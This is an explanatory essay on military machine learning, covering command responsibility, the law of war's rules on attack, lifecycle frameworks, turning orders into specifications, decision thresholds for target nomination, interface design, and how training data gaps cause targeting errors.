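# Military machine learning: risks to command, targeting accuracy and legal compliance from design to use

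## Military machine learning, the chain of command and the law of war

Military machine learning is the use by armed forces of software that engineers fit to data instead of writing rule by rule. They use it to pick out vehicles in drone footage, propose targets, advise commanders and steer weapons in the last seconds of flight. Military interest in artificial intelligence long predates these uses. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) starts with Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972, and a planning tool from the late 1980s that helped the United States move personnel and supplies. AI became a strategic priority only after April 2017, when the US Department of Defense set up Project Maven, a team to speed the adoption of machine learning.

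The armed forces that adopt this software are organised around command and control. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) uses NATO's definition of the term, which covers the authority of military commanders and what they do to direct and coordinate their forces and put orders into effect. Orders pass down the chain of command, while reports and responsibility pass up it. The law of war (also called international humanitarian law) depends on this arrangement. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that contains most of the modern rules on attacks, requires a state's forces to be under a command responsible for what its subordinates do, with a system of discipline that enforces the law. A soldier who shoots the wrong person has a superior, who also has a superior, but software is part of this chain only through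 the people who order, build, approve and use it.

### Three kinds of system

A recognition model assigns a label to an image, a sound or a radar return, usually with a score for how closely the input resembles what the model learned under that label. Project Maven's first models were of this kind, and by the end of 2017 American analysts were using them to mark people and vehicles in drone video from the campaign against Islamic State. These models draw a box around an object on the screen, but someone still has to work out whether the object matters.

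A decision-support system gives people analysis or recommendations, such as a list of possible targets, but does not use force itself. Trabucco and Larsen describe Israel's Gospel, a well-known example, as combining data from drones, satellites and other sensors so that commanders can make targeting decisions quickly. Another Israeli system, Lavender, analyses patterns of behaviour to help identify people as combatants.

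An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats have argued for years over the exact wording, but the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) has provisionally agreed on one description. Its *Rolling text* (2025) describes such a system as an integrated combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone seems to fit. It recognises objects, navigates by sight when jamming blocks satellite positioning, and has a fully autonomous mode. Trabucco and Larsen say reports have confirmed that mode's use in operations. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, likewise mentions various reports of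 Ukrainian loitering munitions (drones that circle until a target appears and then dive into it) using force without human approval in the final stage. Both accounts rely on the same journalist, David Hambling, so the evidence is thinner than it looks.

These categories describe uses more than machines. The same recognition model can mark trucks for an analyst, feed a target list, or guide a drone whose operator has lost the radio link. Autonomy also doesn't require machine learning. Conn and Bode (2025), in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, point to air defence systems, which at least 89 militaries have, and which typically include an automatic mode that detects and fires on targets within limits programmers set in advance. The categories still matter because they determine which rules apply. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in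 weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not decision support, an omission Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise in *AI Decision Support Systems*. The directive therefore doesn't cover a system that ranks targets for a human to approve, even if the ranking strongly influences the approval.

Militaries have adopted large language models, the text-producing models behind chatbots, largely for decision support. Anthropic's model Claude reportedly works inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, a fielded American decision-support system. Unlike a recognition model, which returns a label, a language model can read intercepted messages and social media posts, combine them with imagery and write a ranked list with reasons. It can also produce fluent statements that are false. Much military use is more mundane. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes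 the US rollout of GenAI.mil as part of an effort to relieve people of routine tasks, but places such tools on a spectrum from analysis towards greater autonomy. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls on states to suspend at once all targeting decisions that rest on the output of AI, whether generative or of another kind.

### The targeting cycle

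American and NATO doctrine divide the use of force into a cycle of six steps. First, the commander decides what attacks are meant to achieve and what is off limits. Intelligence analysts then look for people, places and equipment whose loss would serve that aim, and build a file on each. Other staff check the files, lawyers advise, and the commander or a delegate approves the list. Weapons specialists work out which munition would have the intended effect on each target and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. The commander decides which targets to attack and assigns them to units. Each unit plans and carries out its mission, and its crew confirms that the target is still there and still matches the file, breaking off the attack if it doesn't. Finally, analysts assess the damage and the commander decides whether to attack again.

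This deliberate process can take days or weeks. When a target appears during an operation, people have to make the same decisions in minutes, and one person may make several of them.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways give an example of decision support in targeting. Analysts ask a system to find and rank targets in an area. It returns a list that gives a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian harm for each target. A targeting analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. The target then prepares to move, and the analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft or other assets already on station. The only munition available has a larger blast radius, so the system updates the harm estimate. The analyst, the authorising commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk of letting the target escape against the added risk to civilians.

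Named people made every decision in this case, but they all relied on the same software. The analyst chose from a list it had ordered, and the commander and the lawyer weighed a harm estimate it had produced. Previously, separate staffs found the target and estimated the damage, so one could catch the other's mistake. When a single product does both jobs, that check is lost unless someone deliberately restores it.

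### The rules on attack

Three rules govern what these people may do, and *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* (2026) is right that AI does not change them.

Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at fighters and military objectives. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I states it in general form. Article 51 protects civilians unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting, and Article 50 treats a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Article 52 protects civilian objects and defines a military objective as an object that by its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The output of a recognition model is a poor match for this definition. A model can learn from pictures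 to label a bridge, but whether the bridge is a military objective at a given moment depends on who is about to cross it and on what its loss would do for the attacker.

Proportionality concerns attacks on lawful targets. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii) forbid an attack that may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty does not specify how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, so the number of civilians killed does not by itself determine whether a strike was lawful, and even a strike that kills none can be unlawful.

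Article 57 adds precautions in attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and give effective warning where circumstances permit. Anyone in a position to do so must cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Article 36 applies before any attack and requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful to use.

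More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine, China, the United Kingdom and nearly all of NATO. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not, but they are bound in substance by the same three rules under customary law, the unwritten law that arises when states follow a practice believing that it binds them. The International Committee of the Red Cross concluded this in its 2005 study of state practice, and found that the rules apply in civil wars as well as wars between states. The United States accepts distinction and proportionality as binding but disputes some of the protocol's details. Whether customary law also requires states to review new weapons is much less certain.

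### Software fitted to data

A programmed air defence system may contain a line of code that makes it engage any object approaching the ship faster than a certain speed. An engineer can find that line, a lawyer can ask what it means for airliners, and a commander can have it changed. A trained model has no such line, because its behaviour comes from the process that *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes. Engineers collect and label examples, select a type of model, and write a loss function ℓ, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. Training then adjusts the numbers inside the model, θ, to minimise the average of ℓ(f_θ(x), y) over the training examples, where x is an image, y is its label and f_θ(x) is the model's answer.

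Suppose the model is to recognise truck-mounted rocket launchers. The examples have to define what a launcher is, because that expression does not, which is why Ashmore and colleagues write that the data "encode the requirements". If every launcher in the collection stands in open desert, the model may learn to rely on the desert background. Unless someone decides otherwise, the penalty ℓ is the same for mistaking a lorry full of drainage pipes for a launcher as for overlooking a launcher. The person who makes that decision is probably an engineer who has never read Article 57.

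Machine learning moves decisions that affect an attack to other people and to earlier dates. Conn and Bode contrast this with conventional weapons. When such a weapon hits the wrong thing, they assume that the operator or commander made an error, the developer or buyer supplied a flawed weapon, or something damaged it, and that investigators can usually find out which. This picture is somewhat idealised, and they concede that even older automated air defences have shot down civilian airliners and friendly forces. But trained models make the cause harder to identify, since it is difficult to predict when and how they will fail. Human control over such a system is also weakest during use, which most law concentrates on, and stronger in the years of design, testing and purchase. Conn and Bode think it may be unreasonable to hold operators accountable if nobody taught them where the system fails,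 or if it presents data faster than they can read, and that responsibility may have to fall on people involved earlier.

Maurice Chiodo, of the University of Cambridge, adds a group that tends to be left out of this account, the integrators, who link what developers made to the organisation that will use it. The worry is that when so many people share responsibility, no one will be held responsible, and the law does little to prevent that. Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide upon an attack, which excludes a contractor who labelled images three years earlier. Conn and Bode answer that each stage needs a named person and a written handover, and that new legal requirements may be necessary to reach those people. Armed forces could start naming people and requiring written handovers immediately.

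In November 2019 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the UN experts meet, endorsed eleven guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons in the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW's *Final report* (2019). Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to such weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions on their use because accountability cannot be transferred to machines, and states should consider this throughout the weapon's life cycle. Interaction between humans and machines, at whatever stage it occurs, should ensure that the weapons are used lawfully. Accountability requires, among other things, that they operate within a responsible chain of human command and control. States must determine whether a new weapon would be lawful, guard it against hacking, theft and proliferation, and assess risks during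 design, development, testing and deployment. Under the other four principles, states should consider whether the technology could help them comply with the law, avoid describing it in human terms, leave peaceful uses unhampered, and treat the convention as a suitable forum.

Article 36 (2019), a British group named after the weapons-review rule, noted that all the principles date from 2018 except the paragraph on human-machine interaction. The principles are not a treaty, and they do not specify what a developer or a commander would have to do to satisfy them. They cover weapons, so a system like Gospel falls outside them. Seven years later, states have settled little more. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from big arms producers, including the United States and Russia, led to a watered-down agreement at Geneva in November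 2026, with the question of legal force still open. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

### The lifecycle, and what people mean by it

The "life cycle" in the 2019 principles has since become the usual frame for the whole subject. A research group of the IEEE Standards Association, an engineering standards body, published the most detailed military version in 2024. It has nine stages, which the rocket-launcher model can illustrate. Before development, officials ask whether they should have such a model at all and what it must do. The next three stages are research and development, procurement, and testing. The fifth prepares people through training and through the design of what they will see on the screen. Political leaders then decide whether and where to use the system, an operational headquarters sets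 the area, hours and limits, and a unit uses it. The last stage is a review, after which the system is reused, changed or retired. Five activities continue throughout: legal and ethical evaluation, the handover of responsibility and knowledge, training, continued testing and maintenance, and risk assessment.

Other lists divide the same period differently. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025) use ten phases, in line with a UN General Assembly resolution, and include sale and decommissioning. Ashmore and colleagues use four (data management, model learning, verification and deployment) because they cover the model, not the weapon or the army using it.

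Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, identify twelve technical, ethical, legal and strategic concerns across the lifecycle of these systems. Each concern is a question or difficulty that people at some stage must address to preserve human agency. A related toolkit, the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), defines that agency as the capacity to understand a system and reasonably foresee its effects, to deliberate and decide in time, and to act in a way that affects how the system is used. The twelve concerns rest on the claim that nobody can supply this capacity at the end of the targeting process if earlier stages have left it out. The four categories overlap in practice. For example, a recognition model that fails without warning in fog is a technical problem for its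 testers and a legal one for the officer who must verify targets with it. It also becomes a strategic problem if it leads to a mistaken strike on a neutral country's convoy.

Engineers and lawyers can agree to all this and still mean different things by "lifecycle". Dorsey, Assaad and colleagues, in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, report encountering this difference while preparing a joint event for UN consultations. To an engineer, the lifecycle is a sequence of phases that brings a system into operation and eventually retires it, and it serves to show where each test, safety measure and approval belongs. Lawyers, ethicists and political scientists tend to mean the continuing interaction between a technology and the institutions around it. In this second sense, accountability arises from relations among engineers, commanders, buyers, legal advisers and the people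 affected, and does not belong to any single phase.

Dorsey and colleagues describe this as a contrast between a linear process and a recursive one, which seems overdrawn. The engineering lifecycle in Ashmore and colleagues has many loops: a model that fails verification goes back for more data or training, and data from operations can feed the next version. The two sides differ more in what they count as part of the lifecycle. Suppose an army moves its launcher model, unchanged, from a desert war to a crowded city. For an engineer tracking the system, it is still in the operation phase, although a careful engineer will worry about distribution shift, the difference between the conditions in training and those in use. For a lawyer, almost everything has changed, because the people nearby, the feasible precautions and the likely civilian harm are all new. A contract that promises "review at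 every stage of the lifecycle" would therefore require a new legal review on the lawyer's reading, but possibly none on the engineer's. Dorsey and colleagues warn that "lifecycle" can come to mean only a checklist. Their main remedy is a continuous record, from planning onwards, of intended uses, assumptions, test methods, known limits and human reviews.

Much of this literature comes from a small group of researchers. Conn and Bode helped write the IEEE framework they recommend, and Bode also led the toolkit project and is one of Dorsey's co-authors. Agreement among these publications is therefore weaker support than their number suggests. They offer a reasoned case about where control can be exercised, but not yet evidence that armies that follow the framework make fewer mistakes.

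### Three risks that can come apart

Things can go wrong in three ways at any of these stages: commanders can lose control of what their forces do, an attack can hit the wrong target, or it can break the law. A bad strike may well involve all three, but each can occur alone. Suppose a commander orders attacks on rocket launchers north of a river, using drones that carry the launcher model.

In one case, a drone follows a real launcher across the river and destroys it in an empty field. The strike satisfies the three rules on attack because the identification was correct and no civilian was near. But the commander had excluded that bank, perhaps because a ceasefire delegation was due there, and has lost control of the force. In another case, the drone stays north of the river and the model marks a lorry loaded with drainage pipes as a launcher. The operator compares the image with a second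 sensor and a recent intelligence report, both of which indicate a launcher, and the commander approves the strike, which kills the driver. Command worked as intended, and there may be no breach of the law if those involved did everything feasible to verify the target, even though the target was wrong. In the last case, the model finds a real launcher north of the river, parked against an occupied block of flats. The commander knows about the residents and expects dozens of deaths, but orders the strike to destroy one launcher that is already out of ammunition. The attack violates Article 51 even though the target is correct and the order comes down the proper chain.

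## Turning orders and legal rules into design requirements

A trained officer can act on an order to destroy the rocket launchers north of the river by filling in what the commander left out. Developers cannot build a system from that order, so they need a specification, a written list of requirements that the finished product can be tested against. It must state the system's task, the classes of object it will recognise, where it will work, how often it may be wrong, what its users will see and how they can stop it. Whoever writes the specification makes military and legal choices in each of these requirements, often without noticing.

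### From an order to a specification

If a commander wants rocket fire to stop, a developer will probably write down a narrower requirement that is easier to test, such as "detect truck-mounted launchers in drone video". A model that meets this requirement will also mark a launcher whose crew has abandoned it, because the requirement leaves out the purpose of the order. The AutoPractices Project therefore advises officials to write down objectives and boundaries before development starts, including uses for which the system is unsuitable, and to classify its role in the use of force. That role can change later, as Assaad and Dorsey (2025) point out in *Designing Lawful Military AI*: Project Maven moved from video analysis into targeting after its operators experimented with it. An error rate that is tolerable when analysts are sorting footage may be far too high once the same detections can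 start a strike.

An order or legal rule can lose just as much of its meaning when developers choose the list of target classes. A simple classifier has to give every input one of the labels on its list. If the list contains only "launcher" and "other military vehicle", every milk tanker gets a military label. The developers need to add classes for civilian vehicles that look like launchers, and a label for objects that fit none of the classes.

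An order to attack only north of the river becomes a polygon on a digital map, possibly with a start and an end time. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, treat limits on time, area and permitted behaviour as control that people exercise in advance. Such limits do provide control, but the polygon does not include the commander's reason for drawing it. Suppose the south bank is off limits because a ceasefire delegation is there, and the delegation then crosses the bridge and drives north. An officer who knew the reason would hold fire near the convoy, but a drone following the polygon would carry on as before.

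Article 57 requires people to cancel an attack that proves unlawful, so designers have to consider how people will stop the system. A stop button needs a working radio link and someone with time to press it. Boardman and McNeish, who work at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), say live supervision fails when the enemy jams communications, the engagement is too fast, or there are more systems than people can watch. For these cases, the specification has to contain abort criteria and state what the drone does when the link drops. If it flies home, the enemy can defeat it by jamming, but if it continues, the commander can no longer call it off. Some designers would go further and write the mission plan itself as rules that software can execute.

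A NATO research group has tried to make human control testable, as range and battery life are. Boardman and McNeish present the group's draft requirements, which rest on six conditions. The user needs a real choice of actions, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to do so, an understanding of the situation, an understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what it will do. Each condition is written as a sentence with "SHALL", which engineers use to mark a binding requirement. One requires the system to provide "[sufficient time]" for a trained person to understand the situation, predict the system's behaviour, decide and act. Each project must replace the bracketed words with a value and set an acceptance test, probably with real users in a simulator.

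Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the values in brackets. Twenty seconds may be plenty for one launcher in a desert but far too short for a dozen vehicles in a town. Still, a tester can check a figure like twenty seconds and a lawyer can object to it, while the word "sufficient" gives them nothing specific to check or dispute. American policy is similarly unspecific. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies from the design stage, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises its central demand as designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

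### Stand-in measures for legal status

Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, stress that a machine may end up being used to decide either a question of fact, such as whether an object looks like a launcher, or a question of law, such as whether it is a military objective. The legal question often depends on things no sensor records. Of the four criteria in Article 52, a camera may capture an object's nature and location. But purpose means the use the enemy intends to make of the object later, and the present use of an ordinary building may not be visible from above.

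A developer who has to make "military objective" computable chooses something measurable that tends to accompany one, such as antennas, guards or traffic at night. Engineers call this a proxy. *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the law and the development of targeting AI, gives an example that also shows the method's weakness. Vehicles rushing in and out of a building may be ambulances, which would suggest a protected hospital, or they may belong to a busy military post. Someone has to add context to tell which, because the measurement is the same in both cases.

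For people, the test of direct participation in hostilities is harder still. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adopts definitions from a Red Cross study, under which hostilities are the parties' collective resort to means and methods of injuring the enemy, and direct participation is an individual's specific involvement in such acts, as distinct from the general conduct of war. A picture of a man with a rifle does not establish direct participation, since he may be guarding sheep. Afina notes that some tribes in Yemen and Saudi Arabia fire into the air at weddings, so even gunfire from an armed crowd is weak evidence. Civilians also regain protection when their participation ends, so someone who laid a mine on Monday may be protected again by Tuesday, even though the image that led to their nomination as a target is still on file.

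Applying the legal test to phone records requires even more inference. Skynet, a surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency, collected location and messaging logs from mobile phones and, as Afina describes it, looked for patterns that would identify al-Qaeda couriers. Such logs show where a handset went and which other handsets it contacted, but a journalist who interviews militants may travel and call in much the same way as a courier. To conclude that someone is a lawful target, an analyst has to infer that the pattern is typical of couriers, that the person now holding the phone produced it, that this courier's work removes civilian protection, and that the work is still going on.

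Afina nevertheless argues that stand-in measures are not unlawful in themselves, and this limited claim is sound. Early in the debate, Human Rights Watch objected that fully autonomous weapons could not identify fighters who wear no markings. Afina replies that people have always identified such fighters by indirect signs, and that markings are not decisive, since a uniformed soldier who surrenders is protected. Couriers work in secret, so indirect evidence may be the only evidence available. Using several independent indicators can also make a system harder to fool. For example, an enemy can alter the red cross on a hospital roof more easily than the traffic around the hospital.

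Each measure used as a stand-in for part of a legal test needs its own evidence. Afina reports that Latin American states tend to see poor people as more likely to belong to armed groups. If one person in 1,000 in a region belongs to such a group, and members are twice as likely as the general population to be poor, then only two in 1,000 poor people are members. Poverty would be nearly useless for identifying members, even though the correlation is real. A specification should record, for each stand-in, which part of the legal test it replaces, what evidence connects the two, how quickly that evidence goes out of date, and which innocent activities would produce the same reading.

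### Choosing the threshold

A buyer might require only a minimum accuracy rate. In *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing*, Janssens and Middeldorp (2026) imagine a NATO force that buys a radar system for detecting small drones and requires at least 85 per cent accuracy. The manufacturer trains the model only on data from clear, dry weather, and an employee manipulates the accuracy figure to reach the target. In a hailstorm the system triggers too early, the commander responds at the wrong moment with no time to reload, and the force loses its base. The requirement would be weak even with an honest supplier, because a model can meet it without detecting any of the objects it is meant to find. For example, if one vehicle in ten is a launcher, a model that never labels anything a launcher is 90 per cent accurate.

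A better specification treats the two kinds of error separately. Someone has to choose the score at which the system nominates a target. Let p be the probability that an object is a lawful target, C_w the cost of a wrong nomination and C_m the cost of missing a real target, and assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Nominating the object has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_w. Holding back has an expected cost of pC_m. Nominating is the cheaper choice when

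(1 − p)C_w < pC_m, which rearranges to p > C_w / (C_w + C_m).

If a wrong nomination is 99 times as bad as a missed target, the threshold is 99/100, or 0.99. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.8, and if the two errors are equally bad, it is 0.5. Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) is the usual reference for this kind of rule. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, developers can use this ratio directly only if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. A model is calibrated if, among the objects it scores at 0.99, about 99 in 100 are targets.

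That condition is easy to break. Suppose launchers made up half the vehicles in the training data but make up only one in 100 in the field. In the training data, a score of 0.99 meant odds of 99 to 1 that the vehicle was a launcher. In the field, the starting odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1, so unless someone corrects the scores, a vehicle at the 0.99 cut-off is as likely to be a lorry as a launcher.

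The cost C_w also depends on how nominations are checked. If analysts catch nine wrong nominations in ten before anyone attacks, the expected cost of a wrong one falls from 99 to 9.9 (ignoring the analysts' time), and the threshold drops to 9.9/10.9, about 0.91. The lower threshold is reasonable while the checking lasts. If the analysts later start approving everything because the list is too long, the unchanged software will go on nominating even objects with a 9 per cent chance of being wrong.

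Even a correct decision can do harm, as when a strike on a real launcher kills people nearby. Let H be that harm, measured on the same scale as C_w and C_m. The threshold becomes C_w / (C_w + C_m − H). It rises with H and reaches 1 when H equals C_m, so beyond that point no degree of certainty about the target is enough. The treaty's proportionality rule resembles this limit but applies a different test, because it forbids "excessive" harm rather than harm that outweighs the advantage. Sari and Evans add that the proportionality assessment compares things with no common unit and cannot be reduced to a mathematical formula.

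The presumption of civilian status creates a different problem. Article 50(1) covers persons, and Article 52(3) covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as homes and schools. If any doubt at all triggered the presumption, the threshold would have to be 1, which the formula gives only when a missed target is given no weight. States do not read the rule so strictly. Afina reports that Britain and France limited the presumption for persons to cases of "substantial doubt" and preserved a commander's duty to protect the troops. The US manual on the law of war relies on good faith and the information available at the time. Afina concludes that doubt does not always prohibit an attack, and that 80 per cent confidence might be less controversial in a trench than in a crowded district. In the formula, an 80 per cent threshold means that a wrong nomination counts as only four times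 as bad as a missed target.

The law contains no such ratio. Sari and Evans observe that nobody has agreed whether a high level of certainty means a score of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98. Using those scores as cut-offs would mean treating one kind of error as about 2.6, 4.3 or 49 times as serious as the other. But a developer still has to pick a cut-off, and every cut-off implies a ratio. It is better to write that ratio down so that the commander and the lawyer can see it.

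C_m creates a deeper mismatch because the formula lets a more valuable target justify weaker evidence of who the person is. Raising C_m from 1 to 99 lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.5, so the system would nominate a supposed enemy general even if the identification were barely more than 50% likely to be correct. The law does allow the required certainty to vary. Sari and Evans expect more verification from a headquarters that chooses when to attack than from a patrol that has walked into an ambush. But they also describe a minimum below which people must presume that the person or object is civilian, and the formula has no minimum. It also leaves out the option of looking again, which Article 57 requires where feasible.

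Designers could repair both omissions by setting a floor that no value of C_m can lower, and a band of scores below the threshold in which the system requests more evidence instead of discarding the object. Engineers should not choose the floor alone. The AutoPractices toolkit treats risk thresholds as partly political choices and assigns them mainly to political and strategic decision-makers, before development begins. Even then, a score above the threshold cannot show that an attack is lawful, and the commander still has to consider it alongside other information.

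### What the user sees

Whether a commander can do that depends on the interface. Sari and Evans analyse a fictional case from a set of teaching cards that Dstl helped to develop. A commander orders an urgent strike recommended by a decision-support system. The system's data or analysis about civilian movements turns out to be flawed, and the strike causes excessive civilian harm. The system did not highlight its uncertainty or explain its recommendation. The cards suggest that a warning might have made the commander reconsider. Sari and Evans agree that designers should have provided one, but say its absence excuses no one. In their view, a commander violates the law by relying on the output without assurance that the system works lawfully, without understanding its rationale and without considering other available information.

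The AutoPractices toolkit contains the most detailed advice on this stage. For targeting systems, it suggests displaying the combination of data points that led to the target's selection. It also recommends that interfaces offer several courses of action, avoid nudging the user towards one of them, and show when the system is not working as expected. Developers should involve future users in the design and allow for fatigue and stress. In the launcher case, the screen might show the score beside any conflicting reading from a second sensor and the age of the image, since a score of 0.99 looks equally convincing whether the image is ten seconds or forty minutes old.

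More information can also overwhelm the user, so the toolkit recommends that officials settle this trade-off before development and revisit it later. It proposes preselecting information without limiting the user's choices. That is hard to achieve, because choosing which options to show on the screen excludes the others. The advice is sensible and draws on the experience of 49 specialists who took part in the project, but it is not based on trials showing that officers make fewer mistakes with one screen than with another.

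### When developers need to know the law

Sari and Evans find that developers in Britain are often not told what the law requires, although everything so far assumes that they are. The Ministry of Defence's main directive on responsible AI, JSP 936, has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law, and tells firms to get their own legal advice. Many firms now build products with private investment and offer them to the ministry afterwards. Most British AI companies are small, and few could afford an expert on the law of war. Even those that could would not know how the British government interprets the unsettled parts of that law.

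Developers themselves have few legal duties at this stage. British law makes it a crime to aid a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions, and the government can refuse an export licence where there is a clear risk that the product will be used for serious violations. Both rules concern how a product is used. As Sari and Evans read the law, a company or the state may design a targeting system that no one could ever use lawfully. If the ministry then wants to field the system, it must pay for a redesign, restrict the system until it is of little use, abandon it, or deploy it at the risk of breaking the law. The more urgent the need and the more money already spent, the stronger the pressure to interpret the rules generously. Sari and Evans document no British case of this, so the warning is inferred from incentives, but it is plausible.

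Their remedy starts with the ministry, which should separate legal requirements from ethical ones, decide what the law demands for particular uses, and turn those demands into performance requirements that firms can build to. A central legal team should then advise companies early, including start-ups that have never sold to the armed forces. The team that already reviews new weapons is the obvious candidate, but it has no mandate to support industry and is short of capacity. Assaad and Dorsey want legal duties considered in the planning phase, and would make suppliers demonstrate compliance before a state buys anything.

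Janssens and Middeldorp warn that if a legal department demands proof during development that a machine-learning application can distinguish civilian from military objects, there may be no good answer, and the department may stop a useful project. For example, a radar model that picks small drones out of ground clutter does not select targets. Whether its use respects distinction depends on the attached weapon, the operators and the surroundings. They argue that passing a distinction test in the laboratory would give a false sense of compliance.

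Janssens and Middeldorp propose to begin with a capability gap, something existing equipment cannot do. Lawyers, engineers and military users then write a scenario that specifies the legal basis for using force, the type of conflict, the environment and the risk to critical infrastructure. They analyse the system in that scenario to find requirements, which they write into policies, standards and purchasing procedures. The main requirement Janssens and Middeldorp derive is pre-registration, in which the developer records the research design, the choice of data, its likely errors and all later updates, so that others can challenge the accuracy figure. In another of their invented cases, a start-up trains a detector only on fixed-wing drones, and it misses the rotary-wing drone that disrupts a city event. Pre-registration would have exposed this gap in the training data before the purchase.

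The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Sari and Evans want the state to explain what the law requires for a specific use, while Janssens and Middeldorp object to a demand for proof without a specific use. A ministry could ask the radar developer for detection rates by drone type and weather, and consider distinction only for the complete system in a realistic scenario. It would still have to do so before the design became too expensive to change.

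Janssens and Middeldorp think that no commander can check a model's output in real time, and conclude that the output must be good enough to trust "blindly". Sari and Evans accept that commanders may rely on other people's testing, but still require them to consider whatever other information is reasonably available. Their reading fits Article 57 better. Commanders would still need to consider that information if experiments were pre-registered, because a dishonest employee can falsify a registered experiment too. Pre-registration does give the buyer something to check, if the buyer asks in time. In the hailstorm case, the military requested the research design only after the purchase, and the manufacturer refused to provide it, citing trade secrets.

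## How training data and labels cause targeting errors

A developer with a good specification for a launcher model still has to collect images, have people label them and train the model on the labelled images. Each step can cause the model to learn something that isn't in the specification. Ukraine is the best public example because its government advertises its battlefield data to companies and allies.

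The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes Avengers Labs, a platform with 5 million annotated video frames. Most come from DELTA, the system in which Ukrainian forces share drone video and other reports. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed attack drones. Companies use them to train models for drones that steer themselves to a target an operator has picked, and for machines that enter an area and find targets themselves. According to the ministry, a detection system trained on the frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70 per cent of enemy targets. That figure means little without a false-alarm rate, which the ministry did not give, because a system can find more targets simply by marking more objects, including ones that are not targets.

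More than 100 Ukrainian firms use the Brave1 Dataroom, which holds images of aerial targets from different sensors, in different weather and at different times of day (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*). Ukraine promised Germany access to its battlefield data in April 2026 and signed an agreement in August that makes Britain the first foreign partner in Avengers Labs (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain is considering using the data for decision support and target identification.

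### Places and equipment missing from the data

Drone footage of combat zones probably shows few school buses, market stalls or tractors at work, because many civilians have left. A British force might use a model trained on that footage in a city full of all three. In a similar example, Afina says that if drones will fly where Bedouin tents are common, the training data must contain enough tents to keep the model from mistaking them for makeshift command posts. Even a large dataset can lack this coverage. The US Army Research Laboratory reportedly used 500,000 images to train a program to recognise faces in the dark, but the images showed only 395 people.

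Several recent experiments have tested models in places that were not in their training data. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a network to tell apart 40 types of civilian vehicle in two open landscapes, using images from synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. The network was right 96.8 per cent of the time on new images from the same landscapes, but only 22.8 per cent of the time on images from a factory, an urban area and woodland.

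To find out why, Shaya blanked out the vehicles and retrained the network. It still named the missing vehicle correctly in 75.6 per cent of images from the familiar landscapes, but in only 6.9 per cent from the new ones. The network had evidently used the ground around a vehicle as a clue to its type, which could happen if each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground during collection. Military data have the same flaw. MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles, has been the standard test for over 25 years. Shaya's network scored 99.1 per cent on it with the vehicles visible and 73.3 per cent with them blanked out, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

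When Shaya cropped the images to the vehicle and a narrow margin around it, accuracy in the new places rose only from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent, so most of the loss had some other cause. Using a network already trained on about 180,000 radar images did not solve the problem either.

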